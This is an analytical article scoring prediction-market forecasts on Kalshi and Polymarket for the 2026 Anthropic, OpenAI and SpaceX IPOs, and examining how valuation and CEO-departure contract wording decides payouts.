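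The year-end forecast was less impressive than its score. In June, traders put the chance that Anthropic would confirm an IPO by the end of October at 86%, and by the end of the year at 89%. That left only 3% for November or December, when the confirmation came. Traders were right about 2026 mainly because they expected the IPO to have happened by the end of October. Taken literally, the June prices also implied that if Anthropic missed that date, it had only about a one-in-five chance of confirming by the end of the year (3 ÷ 14). By 19 October, with the 1 November contract close to worthless, the year-end contract stood at 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026), which took its figures from CNBC. Either traders had learned a good deal about Anthropic's plans since June, or the 3% had never been a considered forecast. The second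 is quite possible, since the two June prices came from separate, thinly traded contracts and from slightly different days.

The year-end forecast also became less accurate as the event approached. Its squared error rose from 0.012 in June, when the forecast was 89%, to 0.063 in October, when it was 75%. By October, a lower valuation range had disappointed some investors, according to EconoTimes, and shares in companies tied to AI were under pressure. Given that evidence, 75% may have been a sensible forecast, even though June's scored better.

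Polymarket's price for a first trade by 31 December followed a similar course. It was 82% on 25 August, according to Orrery, and had fallen to 68% on 5 November, ten days after the public S-1 and two weeks before the listing. That day, Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* had "by 18 November" at 9% and "by 19 November" at 23%, so traders put the chance of a debut on 19 November, the actual day, at 14%. They put the chance of a debut on 20 November slightly higher, at 19%.

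Some of those daily figures were poor guides to the market price. The 49% displayed for 23 November was the midpoint between a bid of 35 cents and an ask of 62 cents, a gap of 27 cents.

At least one statistical model was less accurate than the traders. In early June Octagon AI published its estimates beside Kalshi's prices for five deadlines from 1 July to 1 November, all of which Anthropic missed. The model put the chance of a confirmation before 1 November at 100%. Its estimates had an average squared error of 0.40, compared with 0.28 for Kalshi's prices.

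These scores can't show whether Kalshi's prices are well calibrated. An 86% forecast should fail about one time in seven, so a single failure is consistent with good calibration. The four rows of the table aren't independent tests, because a single date decided all of them. If the SEC had declared the S-1 effective on 30 October, nineteen days earlier than it did, the third row would have changed from No to Yes and the average error would have dropped from 0.295 to 0.115, even though the traders' judgement in June would have been no better.

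### Kalshi against Polymarket

The two exchanges use different tests for nearly the same event. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) compares their contract prices for SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, using trading records collected by the data company Dune. The prices should be close, because confirmation and the first trade are normally one or two business days apart.

On 24 June, Kalshi's price implied a 60% chance that Anthropic's listing would be confirmed by 30 September, while Polymarket's implied a 21% chance that its shares would be trading by then. Armani attributes the gap to uncertainty about whether the listing would come before or after 30 September, with traders expecting confirmation just before the cutoff.

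The difference in the contracts' terms can explain only a small part of the price gap. Suppose someone had bought No on Kalshi for 40 cents and Yes on Polymarket for 21, or 61 cents for the pair. If Anthropic had confirmed its IPO and started trading by 30 September, the Polymarket contract would have paid a dollar. If it had done neither, the Kalshi contract would have paid a dollar. The pair would have lost only if Anthropic confirmed by 30 September and its shares first traded in October. For 61 cents to be a fair price, the probability of that case had to be 39%, and nobody had grounds to think it was that likely.

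A better explanation, from Armani's notes on method, is that the exchanges have separate users and nobody was trading between them to close the gap. The Information reported that Polymarket offered its bets on private companies only to customers outside the United States, which would have kept out many of Kalshi's users. Polymarket's market on Anthropic was also tiny. Total trading there grew from $12,000 to $197,000 in three weeks of June, and Armani found that the price corrected as the money arrived.

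Neither event happened by 30 September, so Polymarket's lower forecast of 21% was better. For 31 December, Kalshi's 89% was better than Polymarket's 74%. Polymarket's traders also made the error about October. On 25 August, their price for a listing by the end of October was 72%.

Kalshi and Polymarket prices were nearly the same for SpaceX's IPO. On 1 April, both implied a 72% to 74% chance of an IPO by 30 June. SpaceX submitted its confidential S-1 that day and neither price moved, presumably because traders already expected it. On 15 May, a report of a faster timetable, with dates and a ticker, raised both from the high 70s to above 90%. The public S-1 five days later raised them to about 97%. Kalshi's contract reached 99% on 4 June and Polymarket's on 6 June, and the shares began trading on 12 June.

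One reason for the agreement is that the deadline was more than two weeks after the listing, so a gap of a day or two between confirmation and trading could hardly matter. Another is that traders put about $4.8 million into the SpaceX contracts across the two exchanges, ten times as much as they had put into Anthropic's by late June. In the last two weeks, almost all of the trading was on Polymarket, with about $420,000 against $1,000 on Kalshi, where the price left little doubt about the outcome.

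Armani writes that the two SpaceX contracts resolved together when the shares opened. On a strict reading of Kalshi's terms, its contract should have resolved slightly earlier, when the SEC declared the S-1 effective or SpaceX set the price. If Kalshi handled its Anthropic contract the same way, that contract resolved on 19 November, a day after the event that met the criterion.

### Which company would go first

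Kalshi also had a contract on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would go public first. OpenAI was at about 75% in late May, but by 8 June Anthropic was at 76%. The obvious cause is Anthropic's announcement of its draft S-1 on 1 June. The draft could not settle any of Kalshi's IPO contracts, but it showed traders which company was further along.

OpenAI may not have filed anything by then. Armani refers to reports on 20 May that OpenAI was expected to file confidentially around 22 May, and treats Anthropic as the second of the two to file. Kalshi's newsletter of 5 June said that Anthropic had filed first and that OpenAI's expected filing had not happened. If traders had bought OpenAI in May because they expected a filing within days, they had a reason to sell when none came.

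McIntyre (2026) reported in *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says* that Anthropic had reached 93% and OpenAI was at 11% by 14 September. The 93% is a price that a handful of traders could have set, though McIntyre took it to mean that 93% of the people making predictions favoured Anthropic. The figures add up to 104% because each company had its own quotes.

Anthropic was first to have an effective S-1, to price its shares and to start trading, so the contract's exact wording cannot have affected the result. Kalshi's payout date for this contract is not known either. The squared error of the market's forecast fell from 0.56 in late May, when OpenAI was the favourite at 75%, to 0.058 on 8 June, when Anthropic was at 76%, and to 0.005 in September, when Anthropic was at 93%.

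### OpenAI's fading chances of a 2026 listing

On 2 June, Kalshi's traders still put the chance of OpenAI confirming an IPO in 2026 at 86%, and Polymarket's traders put the chance of a first trade by 31 December at 71%. By 24 June, these had fallen to 64% and 53%. The chances of meeting a 30 September deadline fell more steeply, from 59% to 24% on Kalshi and from 39% to 15% on Polymarket, so at that stage traders mostly expected a delay.

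In September OpenAI's Sam Altman said that going public in 2026 did not make sense amid concerns about AI safety. By 19 October Kalshi's price for the year-end contract had fallen to 3%, the latest price available, according to EconoTimes. (CNBC, which reported the figure, has a commercial relationship with Kalshi that includes a minority investment.) The contract runs until 31 December. If OpenAI does not confirm an IPO by then, the 2 June price will have a squared error of 0.74, the same as the price for Anthropic before 1 November.

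Kalshi had contracts on 23 companies still open on 19 October, and only Anthropic's was above 50%. Besides OpenAI's, three others had fallen after reaching roughly 50% or more: the payroll company Deel to 3%, the data company Databricks to 1% and the financial technology company Plaid to 10%. If neither OpenAI nor any of these three confirms an IPO this year, at most two of the six contracts that had reached about even odds will pay Yes, those on SpaceX and Anthropic.

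That is only weak evidence that traders are too quick to believe in an IPO. Even in a well-calibrated market, six contracts that had reached 50% would produce two or fewer successes by chance about one time in three. CNBC also chose which former favourites to mention. And the six companies' outcomes were not independent, because all six were trying to sell shares in the same year, when the number of US IPOs was running a third below 2025.

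## Contracts on company value and on who is in charge

Traders could bet on Anthropic's value once its shares had a price, but apparently not on Kalshi. In late May 2026 The Information reported that Kalshi offered no contracts on valuations, earnings or share prices. No Kalshi contract on the value of Anthropic, OpenAI or Nvidia, or on which company is the world's most valuable, is known to have opened since. All the valuation odds below come from Polymarket and other markets.

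The reason is probably legal. US law gives the CFTC authority over most swaps but leaves "security-based swaps" to the SEC. These include contracts on an event at a single company that directly affects its accounts, financial condition or obligations, even if the company is private, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement*. Gabe Rosenberg, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, told The Information that contracts referring directly to a security fall under the SEC, and that only national securities exchanges can offer them to ordinary investors.

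Kalshi also offers contracts on business results, such as Tesla's vehicle deliveries, whose legal status is unclear. The two regulators have jointly asked for comments on how to classify event contracts, according to Seward & Kissel's *Prediction Markets and the Security-Based Swap Question*. Finance Magnates' *Citadel Securities Wants SEC Oversight of Company-Linked Prediction Bets* reports that two securities exchanges, Cboe and MEMX, have asked the SEC to allow yes-or-no options on company results. A change of chief executive does not in itself alter a company's accounts, which may be why Kalshi has been freer to list contracts on leadership.

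### Which shares, and at what price

A company's value is its share price times its number of shares, and there are two common ways to count the shares. Basic market capitalization uses the shares currently outstanding. Fully diluted valuation also counts the shares that would exist if all options, awards and convertible securities became shares.

Anthropic's basic and fully diluted valuations differed by about $400 billion. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion basic and roughly $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to Duprey's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (2026). Those figures imply about 13.3 billion basic shares and 18.1 billion fully diluted shares. The table applies the same counts to the opening price, from Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), and to the closing price, from Stan's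 *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

| Anthropic, 18–19 November 2026 | Share price | Basic | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83 | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade | $111.50 | $1.48 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| First-day close | just over $97 | $1.29 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

Constantin's article says that the first trade valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, which is true only on the diluted count.

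Contracts with similar titles use different cells of this table. Polymarket's contract on Anthropic used the basic share count and the first-day close. Its contract on OpenAI uses the diluted share count and the final offer price, and ignores all trading after the listing, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI's IPO valuation be less than $1T?*. A third rule, in Accrue's *OpenAI $1t+ IPO before 2027?*, multiplies the offer price by the outstanding shares. For Anthropic, the three rules give $1.29 trillion, $1.50 trillion and $1.10 trillion, respectively.

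### Why the odds of a $1.5 trillion close collapsed

On the morning of 19 November, Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 27.95% chance of closing its first day above $1.5 trillion, down from 89.6% a month earlier, according to Duprey. Most of the fall probably came from the share count rather than a loss of confidence in the company. The rule used the basic count, so the shares had to rise 36%, to about $113, for Anthropic to reach $1.5 trillion, although it was already worth about that much at the offer price on the diluted count.

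Traders seem to have noticed this late. On 4 November, nine days after Anthropic published its S-1, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* still showed about a 91% chance of a value above $1.5 trillion and only a 6.5% chance of one between $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The chance of the lower valuation reached about 40% on 18 November and 62% the next morning, even though Anthropic had just priced its shares above the expected range, which normally indicates strong demand.

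Traders in other markets had not turned pessimistic either. Perpetual contracts, which are futures with no expiry date, implied a value of about $1.7 trillion two days before the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026). A futures price on Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* was $1.739 trillion on 18 November. If these were diluted values, they implied a share price of $94 to $96, close to the next day's closing price. If they were basic values, they implied about $130, a much larger first-day gain than the 27% that early informal trading had suggested.

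A rough calculation can separate the effect of the share count from that of demand. It assumes that everyone trading on 4 November was using the diluted count. A share price of $113 corresponds to about $2.04 trillion diluted, and traders put the chance of a value above $2 trillion at only about 8%. Switching to the basic count would therefore have cut the odds of closing above $1.5 trillion from 91% to about 8%, even with no change in share price expectations. The actual figure on 19 November was 28%, so those expectations may even have risen. The 8% is only a rough guide, because some traders had surely read the rule by 4 November and only about $319,000 had changed hands in the whole market. Still, the calculation suggests that a collapse in demand is unlikely.

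The range from $1.25 trillion to $1.5 trillion should have won under the rule. The squared error of the forecast for a close above $1.5 trillion was 0.80 a month before the listing and 0.08 on the morning of the listing.

Even with the basic share count settled, the date of the count could have mattered. Anthropic was also selling $26 billion of shares privately at $83, or about 313 million shares. These were worth about $30 billion at the close, when Anthropic's market value exceeded $1.25 trillion by only about $40 billion. If the $1.1 trillion estimate included the private shares, leaving them out would have put the company's value barely above $1.25 trillion. Because the estimate is rounded, the true figure without them could have fallen on either side of that threshold. Polymarket's rule relies on the exchange's official listing page, according to Struct's *Anthropic IPO Closing Market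 Cap*, so the outcome could have depended on how quickly Nasdaq updated the share count.

### Touching a level and closing above it

Some contracts pay if a company's value reaches a level at any time before the deadline, and others pay only if it is above the level at the close. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's value, based on the basic share count, reached $1.48 trillion and closed at $1.29 trillion, so a contract on reaching $1.4 trillion would have paid, but one on closing above it would not.

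As a rule of thumb, a price is twice as likely to touch a level above its starting point as to close above it. This assumes that the price moves smoothly and is always as likely to rise as to fall, so once it touches the level, it has an even chance of closing above it. A 40% price on a touch contract is therefore consistent with a 20% price on a closing contract. The rule works badly for a first day of trading, when the price can jump at the open.

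In May 2026 Polymarket launched touch contracts on private companies (Breen, *Inside the First Polymarket Private Valuation Markets for OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic*). The contracts use data on private share sales from Nasdaq Private Market. Late that month, traders gave Anthropic a 93% chance of reaching $1 trillion by the end of June and OpenAI a 20% chance, according to The Information. By the rule of thumb, the OpenAI price implied only about a 10% chance that the company would be worth $1 trillion at the end of June, rather than just reaching that value at some point before then. This estimate is rough because private share prices move irregularly.

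A contract's title and rule can also differ on whether the valuation must rise or fall. An undated copy of Polyguana's *Will Anthropic's valuation hit (LOW) $600B by December 31?* shows a 5% chance, which makes sense only as the chance of a fall to $600 billion. But under the first sentence of the rule, the contract pays Yes if the valuation "reaches or exceeds" that amount, and investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

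### Nvidia and the world's largest company

Polymarket's contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the close on 31 December 2025 drew $14 million in trading, according to Struct's *Will Nvidia be the largest company in the world by market cap*. Its resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting", so the share count depends on which websites and newspapers report the ranking. The same question for the end of 2026 stood at 73 cents in late April, according to Orrery's *Will NVIDIA be the largest company in the world by market cap*. Polymarket also has contracts on specific market values. The bid and ask were five cents apart on whether Nvidia would be worth less than $4 trillion at the end of 2026, according to Orrery's *Will Nvidia’s market capitalization be less than $4.00T*.

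Contracts on specific levels add little to what the options market already shows. A trader can buy an option to purchase a share at $100 and sell an option to purchase it at $101. The pair pays a dollar if the share ends at $101 or higher and nothing if it ends at $100 or lower, which is almost the same bet as an event contract. If the pair costs 30 cents, the implied probability is about 30%, ignoring interest. Nvidia's options trade heavily, so if Polymarket's prices implied a different probability, the options would usually be the better guide.

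The contract on which company is largest gives information that is harder to find elsewhere, because it depends on how Nvidia moves relative to its rivals. Options on each company separately do not show how likely their shares are to rise and fall together. Contracts on Anthropic's value were also more informative before it listed, when it had no publicly traded shares or options.

### When a chief executive leaves and comes back

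Kalshi launched its first known contract on OpenAI's leadership days after the company's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then within days replaced her with another interim, Emmett Shear. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023) shows that Kalshi certified the contract on the chief executive's post on 20 November, and trading opened that afternoon.

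Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) let traders bet on who OpenAI would announce as its "next permanent CEO". Interim appointments did not count, and an announcement was enough. Altman could qualify even though the title says "new CEO", and bets on him won. The contract opened three days after his removal, so it could not test whether traders would have predicted it. Trading closed on the morning of 22 November 2023, but Kalshi's page gives the payout date as 31 December 2024. If that is correct, the winners waited more than 13 months to be paid.

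Kalshi's later contracts on Altman have different rules. The 2026 version pays Yes if OpenAI's chief executive "(including an interim CEO) changes" by 31 December, according to Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*. Under that rule, Murati's appointment would have settled the contract as Yes, even though Altman returned five days later.

In spring 2025, Yes stood at 15 cents in that year's Kalshi contract, *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?*. Altman kept the job, so the contract should have paid No. For the 2026 contract, Solflare showed 20% on 4 March and 16% on 8 June. If the risk of his leaving was the same every day, the shorter time left in the year would alone have lowered 20% to about 14%, so there is no sign that traders came to see his position as safer. Some of the 16% may reflect the chance of a brief absence with an interim CEO in charge.

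Kalshi also has general terms for people leaving a post, *EFFECTIVELEAVE*, which let it choose the date that counts. It can choose the date when the departure is announced, the person submits a resignation, the departure takes effect, or the person stops doing the job. The default is the date the departure takes effect. If someone leaves and then returns, the contract "may settle on the initial vacation" of the post, and the word "may" leaves Kalshi some discretion. The terms exclude temporary leaves of absence.

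Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia is a good test of these terms. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. No Kalshi contract on Huang's job is known, so the table only applies the wording of existing contracts to his case and Altman's. The last row is a hypothetical contract for comparison.

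| What the contract asks | Altman, November 2023 | Huang, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chief executive change, counting interims? | Yes | Yes, if someone else held the post, even briefly |
| Does he leave, by announcement date? | Yes | Yes |
| Does he leave, by effective date? | Yes | Yes, if the resignation took effect before his return |
| Does he resign? | No, the board removed him | Yes, subject to the same condition if the effective date counts |
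| Who is the next permanent chief executive? | Altman | Huang |
| Does someone else hold the post on 31 December? | No | No, if Huang stays |

If Huang's resignation took effect, a No holder could argue only weakly that his absence turned out to be temporary, because someone who resigns gives up the post, unlike someone on leave. The effective date would matter more if an executive announced a resignation for the end of the year and withdrew it a week later, because a contract based on the announcement would pay Yes and one based on the effective date would pay No.

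Some of Kalshi's other terms require only an announcement. Its contract on X, Elon Musk's social network, pays if X "has, or will have, a new CEO", even if the change takes effect after the deadline. Polymarket's rule on Altman is broader still. Struct's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* counts an absence from the post "for any length of time" and pays as soon as anyone announces a resignation or firing. A Yes on Altman's departure should therefore cost at least as much on Polymarket as on Kalshi for the same period, since an announced departure that never happened would pay only on Polymarket.

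### A contract that pays on a report

In November 2024 Kalshi listed a contract on whether Altman would get shares in OpenAI. According to Kalshi's *Will it be reported that Sam Altman has received an equity stake* (2024), Yes wins if Bloomberg or OpenAI reports before the deadline that he has taken a stake. Investments through venture capital funds do not count, but options, warrants and performance-based grants do, so Yes could win on a grant that never turned into shares.

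Traders saw a simpler summary of the terms. Kalshi's *Will Sam Altman be granted an equity stake in OpenAI this year?* says that the contract pays if Altman "is granted an ownership stake" before 1 January 2026, and that OpenAI and Bloomberg verify the outcome. If OpenAI had made a grant on 30 December 2025 and Bloomberg had first reported it a week later, the summary would have suggested Yes, but the full terms would have paid No. Conversely, a mistaken Bloomberg report of a grant could have led to a Yes payout, because the full terms ignore revisions made after expiration.

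The contract traded at 71 cents around January 2025, on total volume of about $14,000. The background on Kalshi's page gave less reason to expect a Yes. OpenAI had considered giving Altman 7% of the company, worth more than $10 billion at the time, but the board had not decided, and Altman had told staff that talk of a "giant equity stake" was untrue. A report that the board was discussing a grant would not have been enough for the contract to resolve to Yes. No record has been found of how Kalshi settled it.
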